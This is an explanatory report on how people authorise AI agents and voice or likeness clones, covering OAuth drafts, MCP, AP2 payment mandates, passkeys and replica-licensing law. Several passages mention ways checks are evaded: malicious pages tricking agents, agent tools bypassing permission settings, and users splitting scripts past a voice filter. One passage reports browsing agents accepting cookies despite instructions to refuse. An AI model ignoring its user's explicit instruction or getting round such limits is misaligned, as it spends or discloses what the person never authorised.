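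Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft adds the step that RFC 8693 leaves out, but it is not a standard. It expired on 26 February 2026, and the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* page lists it as no longer active. WorkOS was still describing it as new two months later. Drafts lapse after about six months if nobody renews them, so the expiry doesn't mean the IETF rejected the idea.

Several other drafts cover the same ground. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that OAuth has no consistent way to use "act" and similar existing pieces across different kinds of token. The April draft also covers how to classify the actor, which could help a service tell an agent from other software. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), from July, combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), from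 August, identifies the individual agent, obtains consent from a signed-in user and ties the resulting tokens to one service and one sender. It adds no new token entries, which should make it easier to adopt. For now, an agent company can pick any of these designs but can't assume that an airline will support it.

### The Model Context Protocol and NIST

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI systems to outside tools and data, has firmer rules. Its specification of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers that issue tokens to use OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth, and recommends Client ID Metadata Documents, files that software makers publish online to describe the program asking for access. Tokens that work at only one service have been mandatory since mid-2025, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, and the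 July version added a check on which server sent an authorisation response.

These rules show reasonably well which program is calling and whose account it is trying to use. They don't necessarily show whether Alice or a model chose an action, since both could happen in the same program. Authorisation is also optional in the Model Context Protocol. When a program connects directly to a tool on the same computer, it should skip the OAuth process and take its credentials from the computer's settings. NIST warns about a similar arrangement, in which an agent runs under the user's local account and can therefore impersonate the user and access much of what the user can.

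NIST is still gathering views on agent identity. In February its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper made up largely of questions. Its questions include what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September NIST finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens (NIST, 2026), but these cover tokens in general. In November the NCCoE was still inviting comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".

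NIST expects consumer agents to be harder to identify than those inside a company. An employer can register its agents and give each one its own credentials. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the payments company Block already does something like this in production. But an airline has little control over a customer's agent. Under Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find one another, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its name, skills and login requirements. On its own, a card is only the operator's description of its own agent, so it has the same weakness as a ticked box on a cloning site.

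### Tokens beside the spoken challenge

A consent challenge like Speechify's, which uses a new phrase for each recording, has several properties that an airline would also want. Four of them have direct counterparts in tokens.

| Property | Spoken challenge | Token for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The phrase is new, so the recording must be too | The token can carry its start time and have a short life |
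| Single use | The platform accepts each phrase once | Possible, if the issuer adds that restriction |
| Bound to one recipient | Only the customer who requested the phrase can use it | "aud" names one service; a secret key can tie the token to one agent |
| Expiry | The phrase expires, but the clone may last for years | "exp" ends the agent's use of the token |
| The right person took part | The platform compares voices or faces | Depends on how the person signed in |

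A new token can depend on an old approval. If the agent has a refresh token, it can get a new access token this morning based on an approval Alice gave in March. The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to become more important, because agents can keep working long after the user's initial request. An airline that wants to know whether Alice wants a ticket today therefore needs to know when she last gave approval, as well as the age of the token.

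Tokens can provide stronger binding than a phrase, but many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who gets hold of them. NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. With a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the agent uses a secret key to sign a small proof with each request, so a copied token is useless without the key. Tokens also handle expiry better than a phrase does, because a token's time limit applies to the permission itself.

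No entry in a token can show that the right person took part. The "sub" entry identifies Alice only as reliably as the sign-in before it.

### Why a matching voice is poor evidence

To check that a traveller authorised an agent, an airline could try the method cloning platforms use to check consent. The traveller would read out a sentence authorising the agent, and the airline would compare his voice with a stored sample.

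Voice matching suits cloning because the permission concerns the voice, and the platform has both recordings to compare. The airline, however, wants to know whether an account holder has authorised an agent to spend his money. A matching voice shows this only if the words also identify the agent and what it may buy. The airline would also need a voice sample it knew to be his, which it probably doesn't have.

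Cloning further weakens recorded approval as evidence, because speaker verifiers often accept synthetic imitations. An agent with access to a clone of the traveller's voice could record its own approval. An impostor also has more reason to try to beat the check here than on a cloning platform, because he could get an airline ticket or access to a bank account rather than a copy of a voice. If the traveller admits making the recording, it may still help to settle what he asked for.

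### Passkeys as a substitute

A passkey is a better way to show that the account holder took part. It replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The traveller's phone keeps the private key, and the company he signs in to keeps the matching public key. Signing in works like this:

1. The company's website sends the phone a new random number.
2. The phone asks the traveller for his fingerprint, face or PIN.
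3. It uses the private key to sign the number along with the website's address.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

This resembles a consent challenge, but it uses a signature where the cloning platform uses a voice. The random number is new each time and works only once, and a fake website can't pass the signature on to the real one because the address would be wrong. A voice clone doesn't help an attacker. The fingerprint also stays on the phone, so the company doesn't collect the biometric data that causes cloning platforms legal trouble in Illinois.

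Many passkeys sync to a person's other devices through a cloud account. A device-bound passkey stays on one phone or security key, so it is stronger evidence because an attacker has to get hold of that device. But someone who loses the device needs another way to sign in, and an attacker may be able to use that too.

A passkey alone doesn't prove delegation. The phone's prompt normally shows the website's name, not the agent's name or the fare, so the signature shows only that someone unlocked the phone and approved a sign-in. It becomes useful evidence of delegation when a consent screen then names the agent and the server issues a token that records it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases. In *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity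 sector*, McConvey (2026) lists FIDO and the face-verification company iProov among the organisations working on verifiable trust and human approval for agents.

Passkeys also don't prevent some familiar attacks, such as the theft of session cookies. After the traveller signs in, the website gives his browser a session cookie, a small file that keeps him signed in. A thief who steals the cookie with malware can use the account without the passkey. The airline could stop most such thieves by asking for a new passkey signature before every purchase, but the traveller would then have to pick up his phone each time his agent bought something.

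Attackers sometimes send people repeated login prompts until they approve one to make the prompts stop. NIST warns that an agent that asks for permission too often can likewise teach its user to click "allow" without thinking. The user's signature would be genuine, but it would not show that he understood what he was approving. The same would be true if a traveller signed after being wrongly told that he was confirming a refund. A platform has much the same problem when a narrator reads out a consent phrase without understanding it.

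Shared accounts are another limit of passkeys. If a couple have both stored their fingerprints on the family tablet, either of them can use its passkey, and the airline can't tell which of them did. A voice check might tell them apart. Who used the passkey hardly matters for a family holiday, but a company whose staff share one travel login has more to lose, and should give each employee a separate account before it connects an agent.

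### Blocking, tracking and anonymity

People have good reasons not to want their agents identified. An airline such as United, which bans booking agents, could more easily turn away an agent that presents a token than one that uses a borrowed password and looks like a customer. A rule meant to encourage honesty could therefore penalise the people who follow it. Shops could also charge agents more, and companies could keep a record of everything a person's agent does.

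South and colleagues respond to the worry about blocking by proposing that websites direct agents to a separate interface. Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors where they may go, although nothing forces visitors to obey it. A site could use the same file to keep out programs that copy its pages and send agents with credentials to the interface built for them. A site that can't tell these visitors apart has to admit or refuse them all. The proposal works well for a shop that wants agents' business, but it doesn't help United's passengers, because better proof of approval won't lift the airline's ban. Only commercial pressure or a change in the law is likely to do that.

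The tracking problem arises partly because an OpenID provider handles every sign-in and, as South and colleagues acknowledge, could follow a person's agent from one service to the next. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the user. Jones and colleagues also allow a token to represent an anonymous or pseudonymous user, and say it should contain no more data than necessary. Separate pseudonyms make it harder for a hotel and an airline to combine their records, but the provider that issues the pseudonyms can still see both. A stronger option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the agent can carry and show without always going back to one provider. It can also reveal only selected facts, so a wine shop might learn that the buyer is over 18 without learning their name. South and colleagues warn that these credentials would need extra work to match OpenID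 Connect's well-tested support for tasks such as revocation.

Much of what agents do needs no identification. People can compare fares without signing in, and an agent should be able to do the same for them. An airline already requires a traveller's name and payment when he buys a ticket, so a delegation token containing only what the airline needs would reveal little new about him beyond his use of an agent.

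## Stating what is allowed

A consent recording can show that a narrator agreed to voice cloning, and a signed token can show that a traveller authorised an agent. Neither is much use without a statement of what the person allowed. Contracts for performers' likenesses have become quite detailed about this, partly because a union and several state legislatures insisted on it. Permissions for agents are easier for a computer to check, but the formats often have no field for things a traveller cares about, such as whether he can get a refund.

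### The parts of a likeness licence

A careful licence for a cloned voice covers about ten matters. This table fills them in for a narrator licensing her voice for one audiobook, and gives the nearest equivalent for a traveller's AI agent.

| Part | Narrator's licence | Traveller's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Narrating one named novel | One trip to Lisbon |
| Medium | Audiobook downloads and streaming, but no adverts | Airline websites, but no phone calls |
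| Territory | UK and Ireland | Countries the route may pass through |
| Duration | Five years | Until Friday |
| Languages | English only | Languages in which the agent may accept terms |
| Forbidden subjects | No added political or sexual material | Airlines he refuses to fly with |
| Exclusivity | She may license her voice to other publishers | Whether a second agent may book the same trip |
| Training use | No use of her recordings to train other models | Whether the agent company may train on his travel data |
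| Payment | A fee plus a share of sales | The most he will pay |
| Approval | She hears a sample chapter before release | He sees the fare before the agent buys |

Purpose matters most, because a company can easily buy a recording for one job and reuse it for another. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors allege that they sold recordings for limited uses and later found commercial clones of their voices.

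Some of these parts hardly mattered before cloning. A narrator who spoke only English could not have recorded a Polish edition, so her contract did not need to forbid one. Her clone may be able to speak Polish, and she could not check what it said. Training is also a new problem. Making any clone requires some processing of her recordings, so a clause that just permits "AI use" could also let the company use them to improve a general speech model for all its customers.

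Approval rights give the narrator the most control, but they take up her time and delay the publisher. They suit an audiobook better than a telephone system that generates thousands of sentences a day. Advertising falls in between. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and many voice performers, signed an agreement with Narrativ, a marketplace for voice replicas in audio adverts. The agreement lets performers decide whether each advertiser may use their voice.

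### What SAG-AFTRA negotiated with the studios

SAG-AFTRA's main contract with film and television studios, agreed in 2023, treats a replica differently depending on how the studio got it, as the union's member bulletin *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains. An employment-based replica comes from a job the performer already has, for example when a studio scans her on set. An independently created replica comes from existing material, and the studio need not have hired her. Background actors have their own category.

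The 2023 terms require consent for both kinds of principal performer's replica, based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If a studio uses an employment-based replica in the film it hired the performer for, it pays her for the days she would have needed to perform the scenes in person. This keeps the studio from using a replica to avoid paying her, although somebody has to estimate how long the work would have taken. The terms set no rate for an independently created replica, so the studio and the performer have to negotiate one.

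SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new four-year agreement in 2026, with 91.4% voting in favour, according to Screen Daily. The agreement strengthens the replica protections and covers "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that do not reproduce any particular actor, in more detail. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers state they don't intend to give a synthetic performer a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film.

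The two sides did not define that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, but they agreed that a producer must show an advantage over both a union actor and a digital replica of one. If the producer and the union can't settle a case, the union may go to arbitration, where damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned. A limit this vague can still restrain people when a well-funded union can bring a case and an arbitrator can decide what the words mean. But an airline's booking system has to accept or refuse a purchase within seconds, so it needs limits it can apply by itself.

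Other kinds of work have separate contracts. According to *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 commercials contract sets rules for creating and using replicas in advertising, where producers can now generate a new performance without the actor present. The union's 2025 video game contract also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike.

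### When the law rejects a vague clause

Most narrators have less bargaining power than a union. California tried to protect them with a bill called AB 2602, which is now California's *Labor Code section 927*. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services. A replica clause is unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The clause allows a company to create and use a replica in place of work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
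2. The clause lacks a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A missing description doesn't count against the clause if the uses fit the terms of the services contract and the fundamental character of the original recording or footage.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires. A lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights for her, and she must have signed or initialled a document that states the commercial terms clearly and conspicuously. A union must represent workers who do that kind of work, and its collective agreement must expressly address digital replicas.

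Suppose a publisher's contract allows it to use a narrator's replica "for any purpose in any medium". If she signed it without representation, the publisher probably can't enforce that clause for new narration that replaces her own work. But if her lawyer negotiated the same words and the commercial terms are clear, the clause remains enforceable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024), an analysis from before the bill passed, also treats such a clause as unenforceable only when both a specific description and suitable representation are missing. So California protects people who had neither, rather than requiring a specific description in every contract.

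The law can apply to an old contract if the company recorded the new performance on or after 1 January 2025. It leaves the rest of the contract in force, including any exclusivity clause. A narrator could therefore stop her publisher from relying on the replica clause and still be unable to license her voice to a competitor.

The first condition also leaves a gap. A company that uses her clone to record 10,000 personalised birthday greetings might argue that the clone did not replace her work, because she would never have recorded them in person. The law doesn't define "reasonably specific". Naming a novel and its audiobook edition should be enough, and "all media now known or later invented" should not, but courts will have to decide the cases in between.

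New York has had a very similar rule since January 2025. Its Fashion Workers Act goes further for models, whose written consent to a replica must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration. A model can more easily check a contract against that list than judge whether a description is reasonably specific.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness. It can make someone liable for publishing a voice or likeness that they know they have no permission to use, or for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. The Act doesn't specify how detailed a licence must be.

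There is still no federal equivalent. The NO FAKES Act would create a national right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The 2025 version would also have limited an adult's licence to ten years and required a reasonably specific description of the uses. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

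### Rules in ordinary words and rules in public

A likeness owner may also want to set limits for people she has no contract with. In 2025, OpenAI's Sora app let users who had recorded their likeness choose who could put it in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could then type restrictions in ordinary language, such as keeping their likeness out of political videos or never having it say a certain word.

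A user could write limits that OpenAI hadn't foreseen, such as a ban on jokes about her brother, without waiting for the company to add a setting. But a model had to interpret what she wrote. If she wrote "no politics", she couldn't be sure how it would treat a sketch about parking fines.

OpenAI could apply these restrictions because its own software made every video, but they didn't apply to other companies' generators. When OpenAI closed the app in April 2026, nobody else had agreed to apply the restrictions people had written there.

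RSL Media, a non-profit that the actor Cate Blanchett co-founded, is trying to publish rules that any AI company can read. It launched its Human Consent Standard in May (RSL Media, 2026) and opened a free public registry in June. A person can mark their identity as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. "Identity" includes name, image, voice, movement and other personal attributes (Nelson Meers Foundation, *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Protect Identity*).

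An entry in the registry creates no legal obligation. RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) describes the registry as a complement to emerging policy, and a company that ignores an entry breaks the law only if some other rule required the person's consent. An entry could still be useful evidence. Under Tennessee's law, it matters whether a publisher knew that a use was unauthorised, and a company that had looked up a "prohibited" entry would struggle to claim it didn't know. An "allowed" entry is riskier to rely on, because its value depends on how well the registry checks that the right person made it.

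### One flight, written three ways

Suppose the traveller now tells his agent to "book a flight to Lisbon under 300 euros, refundable, by Friday". That would be a good request to make of a friend, but it leaves out where he is leaving from, whether he wants a return ticket, and whether the €300 has to cover a suitcase. "By Friday" could be the deadline for booking or for arriving. "Refundable" could mean a cash refund or a voucher minus a fee.

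The agent can fill some of these gaps from his calendar and past trips, or ask him. But if the request exists only as an instruction, the airline never sees it, and nothing outside the agent prevents a €500 purchase.

The request could instead become an ordinary OAuth scope, such as `book-flights`. The airline can check this scope, but it would also allow a first-class ticket to Sydney.

An OAuth standard from 2023 called Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, makes room for the details. The agent's request includes a list called `authorization_details`, and each item on the list has a type that determines what other fields it can contain. The standard provides a few general fields, such as the actions that the software may take and the data it may use. Whoever designs a type adds the rest. For the flight, an item might look like this:

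```
{
  "type": "flight-booking",
  "actions": ["purchase"],
  "passengers": 1,
  "origin": "PAR",
  "destination": "LIS",
  "trip": "one-way",
  "arrive_before": "2026-12-12T00:00:00Z",
  "max_total": { "amount": "299.99", "currency": "EUR" },
  "refund": "full-to-original-card"
}
```

The server that issues tokens can show the traveller these terms before he approves them. The airline can then compare the terms with the ticket the agent tries to buy.

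When the permission is written this way, somebody has to decide what the sentence left vague. Here "by Friday" means arriving before midnight on Friday 11 December, and a voucher is not acceptable. If the agent chose those meanings, the traveller needs to see them on the consent screen, because a precise permission can still be wrong.

| | Instruction | Scope | Structured permission |
|---|---|---|---|
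| Destination | Lisbon | Anywhere | Lisbon |
| Price | Under €300, with or without extras | Any price | At most €299.99 in total |
| Refund | Some kind of refund | Any terms | Full refund to the card |
| Friday | Book or arrive by then | No date | Arrive by the end of the day |
| Still unclear | Departure city, return flight, bags | Almost everything | Bags, stops, last day for a refund |
| Who can check it | The agent | The airline | The airline, if it supports the type |

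The last row is the main obstacle. The type `flight-booking` is made up for this example and is not in RFC 9396. Under the standard, a server must refuse a type it doesn't recognise. The standard supplies the form but not the industry's definitions, so airlines would have to agree on a type, on whether `max_total` includes a card fee, and on whether a refund that takes three months counts as full.

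### Signed limits on a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, has ready-made definitions for some of these limits. Google announced it in 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, as it explains in Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The protocol uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, still the published version in August 2026, an agent can buy something while the traveller is away as follows:

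1. The agent works out what he wants and draws up two open mandates, one with limits on the purchase and one with limits on the payment.
2. A "trusted surface" shows him the limits, and he approves them. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, because a language model might misstate what he is signing.
3. The agent finds a flight and gets a signed description of the order from the airline.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that exact order and sends them with the open ones.
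5. The airline checks the order against the purchase limits. The companies handling his card check the payment limits. If any limit fails, they must refuse.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds that the agent must repeat back its interpretation of what to buy, and the traveller must confirm this, for example with a fingerprint. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them. The traveller doesn't need his own signing key, because a company checking the mandates may accept the signature of an agent provider it trusts.

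The price limit fits AP2 well. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of payment limit, including a price range, a list of permitted sellers, an overall budget and a range of payment dates. The price limit goes to the companies handling the card, so the airline need not learn that he would pay up to €299.99, which it could use to raise its fare.

Even a number can be ambiguous. The definition says the maximum should be a whole number of cents, but the short example beside it gives the maximum as 100.50. A longer example on the same page uses 20000 to mean $200. A program that read 30000 as euros instead of cents would let the agent spend a hundred times too much. Mistakes like this are easy to fix in a draft, but they show why companies need to test a shared format together before they use it for payments.

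"By Friday" fits only if it means that the agent must pay by Friday, because the date limit applies to the payment, not the journey. The specification recommends giving mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish, and its example mandates expire after an hour. An agent watching for cheaper fares until Friday would need mandates that stay valid until then.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on the purchase itself, a list of permitted sellers and a list of acceptable items, and "refundable" fits neither. The airline's signed order can include its refund policy, as AP2's sample order does with the line "30-day returns", and that would help the traveller in a dispute. But neither limit requires the airline to compare the policy with what he wanted.

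As a workaround, the agent could search first and list only refundable Lisbon fares as acceptable items. The airline would then check that the fare was on the list, but would rely on the agent's judgement that every listed fare was refundable. The list could also go out of date within minutes if fares changed. It would be better for airlines to define a refund limit themselves, which AP2 allows if they give the limit a unique name, a format and a method for testing it.

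Other bodies are working on the same problem. The FIDO Alliance is developing specifications for agent purchases in a working group that Mastercard and Visa members chair. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that fraud detection, dispute handling and regulation will still require knowing what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely share today.

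### Powers that a person has to name

Better formats don't settle how much the traveller should have to spell out. Lawyers have long dealt with this question in powers of attorney, documents in which one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to manage their affairs. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model law that more than half of US states have adopted. Under section 201, a document that lets the agent do everything the principal could do gives the agent broad authority over ordinary matters such as banking, property and taxes. The agent gets certain other powers only if the document expressly grants them. These include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing the beneficiary of a life insurance policy, waiving survivor benefits under a pension, and delegating their authority to somebody else.

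The Act's standard form lists the special powers separately, with a warning that they could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who gets it at death. The principal initials each power they want to grant.

Under both section 201 and AB 2602, general words don't count as permission for something the person might badly regret. AB 2602 concerns how a company will use a replica, and having a lawyer or union can make up for a vague description of that use, but under section 201 no adviser can make up for a missing power. An agent can't make gifts, for example, if the person's lawyer forgot to mention them.

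A similar rule would suit AI agents. General words such as "handle my travel" could cover comparing fares, choosing a seat and buying an ordinary ticket within a budget. The traveller would have to specifically authorise anything that is hard to undo or that most people wouldn't expect those words to cover. This could reasonably include starting a subscription, sending a copy of his passport to a new company, changing how he recovers his account, letting another agent act for him, and giving up a legal claim. For example, if an airline cancels his flight and offers a voucher in exchange for his right to a cash refund, an agent trying to be helpful could immediately accept.

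The list of acts that need an express grant would have to be public. A bank that sees a power of attorney can tell when to look for an express grant because the statute lists the acts that need one. If every agent company kept its own list private, an airline would not know when "handle my travel" was insufficient. Legislatures wrote the list for powers of attorney, but standards bodies or regulators would probably have to write the lists for agents, and different services would need different ones.

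Section 201 also restricts self-dealing. Unless the document says otherwise, an agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't use the special powers to give itself the principal's property. An AI agent provider that earns commission from a hotel chain has a milder form of the same conflict. General permission to book a hotel shouldn't count as permission to choose the hotel that pays the provider most.

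A list of serious acts would miss small acts that add up. Suppose a permission allows one purchase of up to €50 a day for 30 days. No single purchase is alarming, but the agent could spend €1,500 in total. AP2's budget limit counts earlier purchases, so with a budget of €200, the fifth €50 purchase would fail.

Representation is the part of AB 2602 that carries over least well to AI agents. Nobody will hire a lawyer before letting an agent book a €300 flight, and travellers have no union to negotiate their agents' terms. A consumer group could draft standard permissions for common tasks, and an agent company could adopt them as defaults. But unlike a union, the group couldn't call a strike if the company preferred its own terms.

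### What nobody can list beforehand

Some people will object that all this defeats the purpose of having an agent. The traveller delegated the booking because he didn't want to think about origins, stops and refund deadlines. A good human assistant knows that he hates early starts and that he would happily pay €5 more to avoid one. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but what counts as "close" depends on the venue, the seats left and the person.

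Structured limits can also block purchases the traveller would have wanted. AP2's price range works in one currency, so if the limit is in euros and the airline charges $280, the payment fails, even though a person would convert the price and see that the ticket is cheap enough.

The objection is right about preferences but less convincing about powers. A limit of €299.99 still lets the agent choose among all the flights within it, using everything it knows about early starts. The law of powers of attorney combines limits and preferences in a similar way. It reserves a few dangerous acts, and the agent is otherwise expected to follow the principal's reasonable expectations, as far as the agent knows them, and act in the principal's best interest. For software, the airline could check the few firm limits while the agent applies the softer preferences, with the traveller's original sentence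 kept alongside them in case of a dispute.

When the agent can't tell whether something is allowed, it can ask. AP2 also lets a seller bring the user back to confirm, for instance when the request doesn't identify a specific product. This works if the traveller is awake. If the only refundable fare costs €310 and is about to sell out at three in the morning, the agent has to wake him or lose the fare. He could have allowed an extra 5% for such cases, but that would only have raised the limit to about €315, and a €320 fare would still exceed it.

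## Enforcing limits at the moment of use

A written limit needs something to enforce it. If a narrator forbids political scripts, somebody has to notice when a customer submits one and refuse to generate the audio. Similarly, a traveller's €299.99 limit requires something to stop a €500 purchase. Likeness platforms can enforce limits more easily than agent companies because the clone usually sits on their own servers.

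### Checking the script

ElevenLabs applies Live Moderation, its optional filter for shared voices, when a customer submits a script. If the text falls into a prohibited category, the filter is supposed to block it. Otherwise the customer gets the audio, though ElevenLabs warns that the check may delay it.

The narrator can only choose whether to turn the check on, and turning it on later doesn't affect customers who already use her voice. ElevenLabs chooses the categories and uses software to decide whether each script falls into one. The terms don't list the categories or give her a way to add one, so she can't use the check to keep her voice out of gambling adverts unless gambling is already covered.

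The software can check the words but not their purpose. "Hi Gran, I've lost my phone, can you text me on this number?" could be a line from a radio play or the start of a scam. A murderer's threats in a crime novel look much like real ones. A strict filter will block some of the novel, and a lenient one will let some scams through. ElevenLabs gives no figure for either kind of error. A customer might also get past the check by generating a message in harmless pieces and joining them afterwards.

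### Checking a video before it exists

Synthesia moderates every video before generating it, with software making the first check and human moderators overseeing the process (Voica, 2026, *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*). Stock avatars usually have tighter rules, to protect the likenesses of the paid actors many of them are based on. Custom avatars have looser rules because customers design them or base them on themselves. Nobody may make an avatar of a celebrity, a public figure or a dead person.

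An automatic decision can be quick, but a customer whose video needs a human moderator waits longer. Some of these videos are what Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* calls "challenging gray-area cases". For example, a company that wants to teach its staff to recognise a fraudulent phone call needs an avatar to act one out.

Synthesia deliberately made its early filters strict, and Voica admits that they blocked some legitimate videos. The company is now trying to reduce these false positives, but Voica doesn't say how common they are or how many harmful videos get through. Until recently, customers could lose a rejected video entirely, including earlier versions. Now they can edit it and submit it again. This is much fairer to customers who made an honest mistake, but unless Synthesia limits the number of attempts, it also lets dishonest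 customers keep changing the wording until the filter accepts it.

### Asking the owner about each project

ElevenLabs handles famous voices differently. In its Iconic Marketplace, a company that wants Michael Caine's voice has to ask for it one project at a time. ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* describes the process:

1. The company chooses a voice and submits a request that describes the project's format, purpose, audience and intended use.
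2. The performer, or whoever holds the rights, decides whether to go ahead.
3. If the answer is yes, the two sides sign a licence.
4. Production starts.

PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices* compares the ElevenLabs marketplace to a talent agency and reports that no audio exists until the rights holder has approved the use and signed terms. Some deals move quickly, but others "may take several weeks or longer".

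A person who cares about the voice can weigh things that a text filter can't, such as whether the advertiser has a bad reputation or the joke is in poor taste. But the rights holder is judging a proposal, so the customer could describe a respectful documentary and deliver something else, unless the licence also gives the rights holder a say over the finished audio. For a dead performer, the decision falls to an estate, which may accept an advert that the performer would have hated. ElevenLabs doesn't report how many requests rights holders refuse.

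This much care is practical because there are few voices and each deal is worth a lot. The marketplace opened with 28 voices, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices*. A narrator in the ordinary Voice Library, who may earn a few cents when somebody generates a paragraph, could not spend weeks on each request.

### Why the platform keeps the clone

All these checks depend on the company hosting the clone. ElevenLabs doesn't let users download or export a voice clone. Other companies' software can use the voice only by sending each piece of text to ElevenLabs and getting audio back. A plumbing firm's phone system that speaks in the narrator's voice therefore needs ElevenLabs to generate every new sentence.

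A publisher could use finished audio to make a second clone of a narrator's voice without asking anybody. Ten hours of narration in the cloned voice is more than three times the three hours that ElevenLabs recommends for its best clones, and the publisher could feed it to free cloning software on his own computer. The Decoder notes that open-source tools make it hard for rights holders to control their voices. PYMNTS adds that the marketplace can't stop a criminal from cloning an executive's voice to authorise a bank transfer.

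Hosting therefore controls only the easiest way to get new audio. This is still valuable because an honest publisher has little reason to use another way, though a dishonest one could make new audio from a recording, given some time.

### Four places to stop an agent

Agent companies don't have a single server through which everything passes, but there are several points at which somebody can apply a limit.

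| Where the limit applies | What it can take into account | How an action gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The relying service | The order, and any limits that came with it | The agent buys from a service that doesn't check |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Every request sent through the gateway | The agent finds another route |
| The agent's instructions | The whole conversation | The model misreads or ignores them |
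| A person who approves the action | Whatever the prompt shows | The person clicks "allow" without reading |

The relying service is best placed to enforce a limit on its own goods, because it can refuse the order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget. The instruction "Reallocate budget to maximize click-through rate" could lead to hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for anyone to approve one by one. The paper proposes that the advertising service itself enforce a budget and a list of approved targets.

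Many services can't check an agent's limits, but a gateway can do it for them. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which checks with a separate policy service and then forwards or refuses the request. According to South, the gateway can also exchange the agent's token for the older kind of key that a service requires. The agent doesn't need to hold that key, so it can't contact the service without the gateway. The gateway's operator is therefore in a position rather like that of ElevenLabs, because each new action has to go through the operator's server.

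A limit enforced at the moment of use only works if the agent can't bypass it. Slides from the University of Texas at Austin describe a program that sends students' grades to Canvas, a course website. A coding agent's permission settings cover the tools the agent calls, so they don't apply to what this program sends. The operating system can restrict the program but can't check whether a grade is right, so someone has to build a separate check into the program. Agents that click through websites cause a similar problem, because they don't use the software interfaces where a gateway would normally be placed.

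Standards can require a check without being able to enforce it. Ou quotes the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, which says that the program running an agent must get the user's explicit consent before the agent uses any tool. The same document says that the protocol can't enforce this, so users depend on the company that wrote the program to ask for consent.

### Limits an agent follows and limits it can't break

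A traveller who gives his agent a card number and a budget relies on the model to stay within the budget. If the agent instead has only a payment mandate capped at €299.99, it can't spend more than that, even if it misunderstands him or a malicious web page tricks it.

An instruction alone can fail to stop an agent. *Invisible Consent* (2026) tested browsing agents on mock websites with cookie banners, which asked for permission to track visitors. The agents tended to accept, because that was the easiest way past the banner. When explicitly told to refuse all cookies, they still accepted in 14.4% of the trials in which they interacted with the banner. The rate varied with the wording of the instruction and the design of the banner. An agent may be more careful with a purchase, since money matters much more than cookies, but the instruction these agents sometimes failed to follow was a very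 simple one.

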